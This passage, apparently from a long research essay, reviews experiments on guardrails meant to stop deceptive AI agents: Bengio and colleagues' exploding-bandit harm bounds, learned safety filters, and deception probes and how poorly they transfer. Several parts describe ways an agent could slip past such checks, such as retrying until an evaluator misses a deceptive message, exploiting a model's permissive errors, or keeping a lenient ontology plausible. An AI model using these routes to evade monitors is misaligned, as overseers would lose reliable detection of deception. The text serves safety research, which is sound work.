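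A separate evaluator with its own models is the most thorough fix, but the agent still chooses which actions to propose. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate. Suppose the evaluator wrongly clears one deceptive message in 1,000, and its errors are independent. An agent allowed 1,000 attempts would get a deceptive message through 63% of the time. Limiting it to ten attempts reduces this to 1%, but an honest agent would also have only ten attempts to find a wording that the evaluator accepts.

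## Simulations and classifier experiments on caution

Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds on harm in a simulated game in which the most rewarding choices are also the most dangerous. The game is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards.

### The exploding bandit

The bandit has ten arms. Each arm has or lacks each of ten features, and the agent can see which. A hidden vector of ten bits determines which features are rewarded. An arm's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If an arm has features 1, 4 and 7, and only 4 and 7 of these are rewarded, its average reward is 2.

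Each of the 1,024 possible hidden vectors is a hypothesis. The agent starts by giving them equal weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every pull. It picks arms at random but favours those with higher expected rewards. If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Otherwise the episode lasts for 25 pulls, or until the guardrail rejects all ten arms.

Bengio and colleagues compared four guardrails, each of which rejects an arm if its estimated probability of exploding is above a threshold C. The first averages over the hypotheses. The second uses the hypothesis with the highest product of weight and harm probability, and the third takes the worst case over the α-rule's plausible set. The fourth uses the true hidden vector, which the others don't have access to. The results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

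| Guardrail | Low threshold | Threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| True vector (cheating) | almost no explosions | many explosions |
| Weighted average | no explosions | frequent explosions, usually less reward than with cheating |
| α near 0 | few explosions, little reward | few explosions, little reward |
| Middling α | similar to the average | similar to the average |
| α near 1 | frequent explosions, more reward | explosions so frequent that reward starts to fall |
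| Highest product | about as cautious as α near 0 | about as cautious as α near 0 |

Even the guardrail that uses the true vector does badly at a threshold of 0.1, because the risk accumulates over repeated pulls. If every pull had a 0.1 probability of causing an explosion, 93% of episodes would end in one. With a threshold of 0.01, up to 22% of episodes could still end in an explosion. Risk also accumulates over a long conversation when a guardrail checks a sales agent's messages one at a time.

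The worst-case rule did not clearly beat averaging. With a middling α, it sometimes had more explosions and less reward, and sometimes fewer explosions and more reward. But this game suits averaging unusually well. The simulation draws the hidden vector from the same uniform distribution that the agent uses as its prior, so the average is a well-calibrated estimate of the risk. The worst-case rule should help most when the weights are misleading, which happens here only by chance.

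Where the limit is set also affects the results. In a 2024 version of the experiment, Bengio and colleagues set it at the highest average reward available in each episode, so the best arm always had a 0.5 probability of exploding. Agents with α near 1 died early and earned little. In the version they published in 2025, they set the limit at an estimate of the highest average reward in a typical episode, and rejecting fewer arms increased the reward, up to a point.

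A separate calculation helps explain why a low α is so restrictive. The theorem requires α to be below δ, the risk of failure, times the true vector's prior of 1/1,024. For a 5% risk, α must be below 0.00005. With α that low, the plausible set before the first pull contains every vector, including the one in which every feature pays, because all the weights are equal. Suppose the limit is 4.1, which is about the highest average reward in a typical episode. If every feature pays, an arm with three features then has a 0.13 probability of exploding. At a threshold of 0.1, the guardrail accepts only arms with two features or fewer. About 57% of episodes have no such arm and end before the first pull. The averaging guardrail accepts arms with up to four features, and 99% of episodes have at least one.

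Bengio and colleagues also ran 10,000 episodes with no guardrail, in which explosions didn't end the game, to see how often the α-rule's worst case was at least as high as the true probability of harm. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. (With a prior of 1/1,024, the theorem guarantees nothing once α is above about 0.001.)

However, the high overall rate came from less dangerous arms. For arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, where errors matter most, a large α usually led to an underestimate. This is probably because a large α admits only a few vectors, and in a typical vector only about half of an arm's features yield reward. A dangerous arm has unusually many features that yield reward, so typical vectors give too low an estimate of its harm probability. A test of a guardrail against deception should therefore report the error rate on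 deceptive messages, since a good average over all messages may come mostly from harmless ones.

The experiment can't show how a ban carries over between ontologies, because all 1,024 hypotheses describe the arms by the same ten features and define harm as a reward above the same known limit. The hypotheses differ only in which features produce reward, and the true hypothesis is always among them. The agent also doesn't plan ahead, so it never chooses pulls to change the guardrail's estimates.

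### Classifiers with ambiguous training data

The bandit's guardrail starts with a complete list of hypotheses. A trained classifier has to find its own, and it usually learns only one, even if several fit the training data. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background would both fit these pictures.

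Their method, DivDis, has two stages. It first trains a neural network with several output heads, each of which must classify the labelled pictures correctly. This stage also trains the heads to make statistically independent predictions about unlabelled pictures from the new setting, such as cows in a desert. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because two heads could use the same feature and give exactly opposite answers. In the second stage, a person labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the most accurate head.

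The main test used photographs of birds on land or water. Lee and colleagues kept only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land in the training set, so the background predicted the label perfectly. They measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis with two heads scored 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two separately trained classifiers.

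When Lee and colleagues used labels to pick the better member of the ordinary ensemble, the score rose only to 36.0%, because neither member had learned to recognise the birds reliably. A guardrail that checked whether such an ensemble was unanimous would often find its members agreeing on the wrong concept. The unanimity guarantees for selective classifiers assume that the right rule is in the set, and ordinary training may not put it there.

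With four labels from the new setting, DivDis did better than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. In another test, each training picture combined either a handwritten 0 with a car or a handwritten 1 with a truck, and the vehicle was the intended concept. Existing methods did no better than chance on new combinations, while DivDis scored over 75% and needed only one label to identify the better head.

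DivDis did less well on a set of celebrity photographs in which the misleading feature only partly predicted the label. It scored 55.0% on the worst group. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which a rival method scored 81.1% when tuned for worst-group accuracy, but only 40.6% when tuned for average accuracy.

DivDis answers every case once it has chosen a head, so it has no refusal rate. A guardrail would keep both heads until a label showed which was right, and would allow a message only if both called it innocent. Suppose that half of all new messages are deceptive, one head has learned the intended concept perfectly, and the other head's predictions are independent of the first's and also split evenly. The heads then disagree about half of the messages and agree that a quarter are innocent, so the guardrail refuses half of the innocent messages. Each additional independent head would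 halve the number of messages it allows.

One correct label on a disputed message could end these refusals by eliminating the wrong head. People can label birds correctly because they recognise them on any background. But a well-concealed deception may fool the person labelling it too, and the guardrail would then discard the right head.

Armstrong's group ran similar tests of concept extrapolation. One of its benchmarks uses the smiling and sad faces with written labels. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong also describes a simpler task in which a picture of one zero above another is labeled "zero" and a picture of one 1 above another is labeled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper left curve of a zero would distinguish the pictures just as well, as would hundreds of other fragments.

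The unlabelled pictures determine which candidates are worth considering. If they include a zero above a one, the system should distinguish the top digit from the bottom one. If they mix the left half of one digit with the right half of another, it should distinguish the halves. DivDis depends on its unlabelled data in the same way. For a ban on deception, the unlabelled conversations would have to include some with a false statement but no false belief, or the reverse. Otherwise, nothing would lead either method to treat them as separate concepts.

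Another test used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through a level to collect a coin, normally at the right-hand end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) confirms an earlier finding that an agent trained with the coin there learns to reach the end, and typically ignores a coin in the middle of the level. When the coin could appear anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training, the agent learned to find it anywhere. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, report that their agent, ACE, solves the problem without a fully defined goal.

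CoinRun is an easier test than a ban would be, because an agent that is unsure whether it should collect the coin or reach the end of the level can do both. An agent that is unsure between two readings of a ban can satisfy both only by giving up everything that either one forbids.

### Constraints learned inside world models

More recent experiments, mostly in robotics, put a learned constraint inside a learned world model. An encoder compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and the model predicts how each action will change that state. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a classifier to recognise failures from the latent state, including some that are hard to define by a formula. It then uses the model's predictions to find the states from which the robot can still avoid failure. The resulting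 latent safety filter checks each proposed action and can switch the robot to a backup policy.

The classifier is a prohibition predicate that the system learns directly in the model's own ontology. This is close to what the commenter on Arbital's diamond problem suggested, because each new model gets a new classifier instead of a translation of the old one. But a classifier can only use distinctions that the latent state preserves.

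*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 163 works on this subject and explains how such distinctions get lost. Two histories may be equivalent for predicting rewards but differ in a variable the system needs to choose a safe action. Some models, such as the game-playing system MuZero, learn only what they need to plan for their task. A model of car sales that merges deceived and informed owners would have the same defect if its only task were to predict sales.

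*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) tests what happens when the training observations omit information that matters for safety. If the latent state captures a dangerous quantity poorly, the controller fails to avoid the danger. If the state captures the quantity but the model predicts its future badly, the controller intervenes at the wrong time. The paper offers two checks that engineers can run before deployment, one of which measures how much information the latent state carries about the quantity. Both checks need an independent measurement of that quantity. Engineers can measure an object's temperature with a thermometer, but they have no comparable instrument for a buyer's beliefs.

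World models also fail in unfamiliar situations. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) finds that they can wrongly predict safe outcomes where they lack data, which makes the filter too optimistic. It may then miss even known kinds of failure. Wang and colleagues add that a planner tends to favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A planner that only searches for high scores can therefore exploit a model's permissive errors without any plan to evade the constraint, which is relevant to the incentive to favour permissive models.

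*AnySafe* (2025) varies the constraint but not the world model. A user sets the constraint with an image while the robot is running. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares representations. It describes a safety bound that holds for any representation, but how often the filter refuses safe actions depends on the representation.

Suppose an encoder maps 90 safe states and 10 dangerous ones to the same latent state. The filter has to treat all 100 alike, so it can avoid the 10 failures only by also refusing the 90 safe states. Engineers can reduce these unnecessary refusals by training the world model to predict safety labels as well as observations, or by adding a second encoder trained only on those labels. Both methods in effect force the ontology to include the concept, and both require people who can label violations correctly.

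### An experiment that varies the ontology

None of these experiments requires an agent to apply the same prohibition across rival models with different ontologies. The comparison of representations comes closest, but the filters it describes learn their constraint from safety labels, so no prohibition has to carry over from one representation to another.

The simplest experiment that would do this could adapt the exploding bandit, whose code is public. The experimenters would keep the 1,024 hidden vectors and add a second family of models that group the ten features into five pairs. A pair model describes an arm only by how many features the arm has from each pair, and uses five bits to record which pairs yield rewards, so there are 32 such models. In an episode where both features of every pair yield rewards or neither does, one pair model predicts exactly the same rewards as the true ten-feature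 model.

The ban would forbid any arm that earns reward from feature 3, instead of forbidding the explosion. The agent would never find out whether it had broken the ban, but the experimenters would know. The ten-feature models can express this ban exactly. The pair models can't distinguish feature 3 from its partner, feature 4, so someone has to translate the ban. If the pair earns reward, there are two obvious translations: a lenient one that forbids arms with both features, and a strict one that forbids arms with either.

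| Features the arm has | Original ban | Lenient translation | Strict translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither 3 nor 4 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Only 3 | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| Only 4 | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| Both | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

The four kinds of arm are equally common, so the lenient translation misses half the violations and the strict one blocks half the harmless arms.

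The choice of translation could matter a great deal. If each family gets half of the prior, each pair model starts with 32 times the weight of each ten-feature model. Rewards can't change the ratio between twins, so once the data have ruled out everything else, the true ten-feature model has a weight of 1/33, or about 0.03. The β-rule with β = 0.8 drops this model, and so does the α-rule if α is above 1/33. The guardrail then relies entirely on the translation, although no evidence has counted against the model that expresses the ban exactly.

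The experimenters would record the number of violations, the share of harmless arms refused, the reward, and whether the true ten-feature model was still in the plausible set. A control with only ten-feature models would isolate the effect of the second ontology. The experimenters could also measure what Wang and colleagues call decision-critical error, which counts a difference between two models only if it changes a safety-relevant decision. Replacing a ten-feature model with its twin would leave the predicted rewards unchanged, but under the lenient translation it would change the verdict on every arm that has feature 3 without feature 4, as long as the pair yields a reward. A later version of the experiment could replace the arms with messages to simulated buyers whose beliefs the experimenters can inspect.

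The same set-up could test whether an agent learns to favour the permissive ontology. Suppose that feature 3 gives a reward, feature 4 doesn't, and the features in every other pair still match. A pair model that treats the pair as rewarding predicts the right reward for arms with only feature 3, and is wrong only for arms with feature 4. Under the lenient translation, an agent that plans ahead could avoid feature 4 to keep this model plausible, and so continue to pull arms that the original ban forbids. The experimenters would count how often the agent avoids feature 4 under averaging and under each worst-case rule, and compare this with the same agent without a guardrail.

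## Measurements of whether language models share a concept of deception

Experimenters can choose how much two ontologies have in common in a bandit game, but for trained language models, researchers have to measure it. Each layer of such a model represents a text as a hidden state, a long list of numbers called activations. Two models' hidden states often have different lengths, and the 40th number in one has no particular relation to the 40th number in the other. If researchers can still find a representation of deception in both models, and a simple map connects the two, translating a ban may be easier than the worst cases suggest.

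### Reading a concept from activations

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Probes are usually linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. The list of weights, w, defines a direction in the space of hidden states. To make a deception probe, researchers collect hidden states from honest and deceptive responses and fit the weights that best separate the two groups. The fitted probe is a candidate for the prohibition predicate H, written in the model's own variables.

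Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for concepts without labels. Its encoder turns a hidden state into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the hidden state by adding up one direction for each active feature. People name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If sellers intentionally caused every false belief in a set of transcripts, the autoencoder may find a single feature for the belief and the intention, although Ward and colleagues' definition of deception requires both.

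### Translation between models

A text embedding is a single vector that summarises a whole text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method for translating embeddings from one model's space to another's. It learns from a collection of embeddings from each model, with no texts in common between the two collections. As in de Blanc's method, translating a vector into the other space and back should return the original vector. Training also aims to preserve the similarities between pairs of texts. Extra networks are trained to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, while the translator is trained to produce vectors that they misclassify as genuine.

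Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million short passages per model, then tested it on new passages from the same source. Among 8,192 candidates, the genuine embedding closest to the translation belonged to the right passage 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. (A few pairs were so similar that they hardly needed translating.)

Medical records were much harder to translate. When embeddings were translated from a model called GTR to one called E5, the closest embedding belonged to the right record only 1% of the time. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, was 0.82. High similarity in E5's space is weak evidence of a correct translation, because a baseline that matched passages almost at random had scored 0.83.

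Jha and colleagues also tested whether translation preserved concepts, which is closer to what a ban requires. For each record, they checked whether at least one of the ten nearest disease descriptions was correct. This was true for 97% of records with E5's own embeddings, but for only 9% with embeddings translated from GTR. The translation put the records in roughly the right region of the space but lost the distinctions between diseases. A ban could fail in the same way when an agent works with kinds of text that its translator wasn't trained on.

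Researchers can also move a single direction between models. They run both models on the same texts and fit a linear map that predicts model X's hidden state from model Y's, so that h_X ≈ M h_Y + b. As *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains, the map then converts a probe for X into a probe for Y:

$$w_X\cdot h_X\;\approx\;w_X\cdot(Mh_Y+b)\;=\;(M^{\top}w_X)\cdot h_Y+w_X\cdot b$$

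The new weights are Mᵀw_X, and the last term only shifts the threshold. A steering vector, which researchers add to a hidden state to change a model's behaviour, needs a map fitted in the opposite direction.

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) took vectors that set the language of a reply and transferred them from a smaller Gemma 2 model to a larger one. The vectors kept nearly all their effect for some languages and lost nearly all of it for others. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with vectors from 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter models in the same family, and the effects followed similar trends in most cases. Each experiment used models from a single family, where the ontologies are presumably most alike. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*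 cautions that a successful transfer shows what a direction does in the second model, not that the two representations are identical.

### Features that depend on the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only their random starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders so that the features in each pair were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

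The two autoencoders for a small model, Pythia 160M, shared 42% of about 32,000 features. The two for Llama 3 8B shared 30% of about 131,000. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others, and many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. An older design was more stable. Earlier work on GPT-2 found over 90% overlap between smaller autoencoders.

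These autoencoders all described the same activations, so the result is about autoencoders and doesn't show that two models have different concepts. But if designers tie a ban to a feature labelled "deception", a retrained autoencoder may not have that feature.

A ban tied to a linear probe is safer. Suppose an autoencoder's decoder rebuilds the hidden state h as Dz, where z is the list of feature strengths and the columns of D are the features' directions. If the probe has weights w, then w·h ≈ (Dᵀw)·z, so the probe is approximately a weighted sum of the features. Two autoencoders with different features can therefore both express the same probe, as long as each rebuilds the hidden state well. This partly supports Lang and Forré's proposal to build human concepts out of such features, since their linear translation needs only a suitable weighted sum.

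### Whether networks converge

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and co-authors proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on one representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that network size had inflated some of the evidence. Common similarity scores rise when hidden states have more dimensions, even if the two networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, which raises the best score by chance.

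To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one network's samples so that they no longer corresponded to the other's, and measured how high the best score could get by chance. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with text. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA, a standard measure of overall similarity, and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a measure of how much each sample's ten nearest neighbours overlap between the two networks. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely in which samples were neighbours, but not in the distances between samples.

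You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, reply that the agreement isn't only local. They compared each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the samples, and found that more capable networks share more of these links too. When they also required the links' lengths to match, the trend faded. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) argues for the stronger claim that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation, which would preserve distances. But it compares the vectors that push a model towards particular words, which may line up better than whole hidden states do.

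If two networks place the same neighbours around a known deception, both may treat those messages as similar to it, which would help a ban carry over in typical cases. But a ban also needs a boundary, and if the distances differ between the networks, that boundary could fall in different places. The ban is therefore least likely to carry over in borderline cases.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) finds that untrained language models are more similar to each other (a CKA score of 0.864) than trained ones are (0.612). An untrained network has learned no concepts, so a high score alone isn't evidence of shared concepts. The similarity that remains after training is mostly in the layers that process the input, before the model computes its answer.

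*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that measures based on correlation can't determine what a representation is about. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and it also applies to deception probes. If an animal's brain state occurs when it sees a horse and also when it sees a cow in poor light, correlation alone doesn't settle whether the state means "horse" or "horse or dimly lit cow".

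### Three claims about deception probes

People who report that a probe "detects deception" may mean any of three things. The examples in this table are invented.

| Claim | Training examples | Test examples | What success would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe works within one model | Llama's lies about trades | More of Llama's lies about trades | Llama's activations distinguish these lies from honest answers |
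| The probe transfers to new situations | Llama's lies about trades | Llama's lies about its own abilities | One direction covers more than one kind of deception |
| The probe transfers to another model | Llama's lies about trades | Mistral's lies about trades | A map can carry the direction into another ontology |

Most studies measure a probe's success by AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random deceptive response higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below that means the probe tends to score honest responses higher.

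The evidence is strongest for detecting deception within one model. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters. Their accuracy was 70% to 80% on models above 7 billion, and over 90% on reasoning versions of those models. By repeatedly removing the direction a probe was using and training another, Boxo and colleagues found about 20 usable directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. Two probes could therefore agree on every training example but rely on different directions, so they might disagree on a new kind of lie.

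### Kinds of deception the probe has not seen

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors trained a probe to distinguish whether a language model had been instructed to be honest or deceptive. In the training data, the same statements of simple facts followed both instructions. The probe reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception that was not in its training data, such as concealing insider trading. However, it sometimes flagged honest responses as deceptive, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

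In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried the same method on Gemma 2 9B with ten datasets. Some came from Liar's Bench, a collection that includes examples of strategic omission and evasion through irrelevant truths, which is close to what the car seller does.

| Probe | AUC |
|---|---|
| Trained on other examples from the same dataset | at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets |
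| Original recipe | mean 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on a few held-out examples | mean 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results | mean 0.797 |

A probe trained with the original recipe detected lies almost perfectly when the model had been openly told to lie, with an AUC of 0.984. Its AUC was 0.374 on questions from the MASK benchmark, which pressures a model to contradict facts it knows. A probe trained with prompts about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697 on the same questions. The wording of the training prompts explained 71% of the variation in the probes' performance, far more than the choice of layer or facts.

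The near-perfect scores show that Gemma's activations contain the information, but none of the probes has a single direction that picks it out in every dataset. The mean of 0.797 also overstates how well the specialised probes work, because choosing the best of many probes after seeing the results partly selects for luck. Natarajan and colleagues recommend choosing probes for particular threats. A guardrail could run several and block a message if any of them flags it, but their false alarms would accumulate, and the guardrail would still miss kinds of deception that nobody anticipated.

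Some of the failures look fixable. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) broke the activations of Llama 3.1 8B into principal components, the directions along which they vary most. A probe that used only a small, well-chosen set of components did nearly as well on three new datasets as probes trained on those datasets. Having a language model choose the components by reading example texts closed 78% of the gap on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test.

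Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, studied Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Ordinary probes seemed to get worse as the models grew. But training the probes on more varied writing styles raised their AUC on unseen styles to about 0.98 for both the 4-billion- and 27-billion-parameter models, though a new style is a smaller change than a new kind of deception.

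*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) identifies an ambiguity inside a network, like the one between harm and recorded harm, that more data of the same kind won't remove. If researchers train a "truth" probe on cases where the task calls for truthful answers, the true answer and the prescribed answer are the same in every example, so the probe may have learned either. When the task calls for a lie, the two answers differ, and a probe that learned the prescribed answer will mark the lie as true.

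Even a high AUC may not be enough for a guardrail. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests agents that use software tools under pressure. Its probe for falsification had an AUC of 0.979. At a threshold that falsely flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1%, it caught 18.9%. A guardrail meant to stop every deception would raise many more false alarms.

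### Detecting deception in another model

*Rift* (2026) tested a deception probe on model families it had not been trained on. Hidden states from different families aren't directly comparable, so the paper converts them to relative codes, which usually describe each input by its similarity to a shared set of reference inputs. The probe reached AUCs of 0.87 to 0.98 on the new families, with a mean of 0.933.

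All the lies in that test came from one role-play template, so the probe may partly have recognised the template. When *Rift* changed the template but kept the family, the mean was 0.873, and seventeen of the eighteen tests with a changed template gave statistically significant results. Transfer between families was more fragile once honest and deceptive prompts had the same length. These results are still the most direct evidence that a direction for deception can transfer between networks, although the networks were lying on request.

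*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) is less encouraging. It compares lies with honest denials that use exactly the same words, so a probe can't succeed by reading the text alone. A "knowledge direction" separated the two on Llama and Mistral, with an AUC of 0.840 on Mistral. It did so only narrowly on Qwen, and failed on a set of only 34 lies from Gemma. The average AUC across each model's full collection of datasets was 0.775 on Mistral, 0.546 on Qwen and 0.515 on Gemma. The AUC was 0.277 on lies that Gemma had been told to tell.

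The falsification result from *AgentDecept* also involved two models, but in a different way. Gemini was the agent, and the probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed a record of Gemini's actions. GLM had no access to information that Gemini had but didn't reveal, so the probe was like an auditor who has the car seller's transcript but not the repair bill.

### Why labels for deception are hard to obtain

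Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Researchers want to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Much apparent deception may be simpler. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens the door, without having any idea what its owner believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. To tell the difference, researchers have to vary what the target knows and see whether the behaviour changes.

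Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is deceiving someone or writing fiction. In one MASK scenario, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether they are still secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it wrote the scene like a story, describing the agent's posture and voice, so it may have been no more deceptive than a novelist. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use, and most rated MASK's prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications.

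This could mean that some of the probes' failures on MASK aren't errors, since a probe that ignores fiction would correctly not fire. But that explanation is less convincing for the 0.374 that Natarajan and colleagues measured on Gemma 2, because the closely related Gemma 3 27B was the only model for which most MASK prompts weren't much less plausible.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen. They think the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case the claim was mistaken rather than deceptive. When Gemini played MASK's characters, telling it that it could stop role-playing almost always made it drop the character's claims.

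They consider several ways around these problems:

- Researchers could use the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. A written plan to mislead is good evidence, but a model that deceives without writing a plan would get the label "honest".
- They could label statements that the model knows to be false. The car seller makes none. However, an evaluator could ask him afterwards whether he knew of any accident, which would force him either to disclose the collision or to lie about it.
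- They could train on simple lies and hope that the probe also detects strategic deception. It might, but without reliable examples of strategic deception nobody could confirm it.

Even perfect labels might not lead to a probe that works everywhere. A chess program may often make a certain kind of attack because its search keeps finding good moves of that type, even though nothing inside it represents the attack. If a model's deceptions arise similarly, they may have no common internal sign. De Blanc's map would then have nothing to preserve, and designers would have to define deception by the model's behaviour.

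### Physical concepts and reflective ones

Yudkowsky and Wentworth have debated which human concepts an AI system would share. Yudkowsky expects some agreement on concepts used purely to predict nature, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less agreement on concepts about actions and what they make possible, and least on reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. For example, an AI might have nothing like human effort, so instead of using the concept "easy to understand", it might sort problems by which of its methods work on them. He also considers human values heavily reflective.

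Wentworth agrees that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" as people do. But an AI that models people may need the concept of what is easy for a human to understand in order to predict them, and designers could refer to that concept even if the AI attached no importance to it. He isn't confident that every such AI would have it. He also expects the first uses of powerful AI to be in science and engineering, which need few reflective concepts. A ban on deception would still need one, because it has to apply to every task.

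One participant in the exchange took Wentworth's argument further, expecting efficient models of human behaviour to contain human values as fairly explicit variables. People often fail to explain what they want, and a predictor can forecast their words better if it represents what they are trying to express, just as knowing the right answer helps to predict students' mistakes. Another participant replied that what people pursue differs from what they claim to value, and that neither may be coherent enough to extend to unfamiliar circumstances.

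The concept of deception depends partly on facts that are useful for prediction and partly on human values. A buyer's false beliefs affect what he does next, so representing them can help a model predict his behavior. Whether a selective truth is bad enough to count as deception depends more on what people object to, and coercion defined by a moral baseline depends on this almost entirely. The ban also applies to the agent's own conduct, so the agent has to classify its own beliefs and intentions. Yudkowsky expects its concepts to differ most from human ones in this area.

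One participant argued that an AI with no human concepts couldn't learn from human books, so any AI that understood our science would probably be able to understand our values. That may be true of the AI as a whole, but some of its hypotheses may still have no translation into human concepts. An agent could understand the word "deceive" and still give most of its weight to a model of buyers that has no variable for belief.

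The experiments on language models can't settle this dispute. These models learned largely from human writing, which is full of talk about lying, trust and intention. They may therefore resemble one another more than a far more capable agent's rival hypotheses would, since those hypotheses might come from sensors and experiments and need only predict what happens next. Mistral and Gemma are an easy pair by comparison, but *The Geometry of Lies* still found that a direction that detected lies in Mistral ranked some of Gemma's lies backwards.
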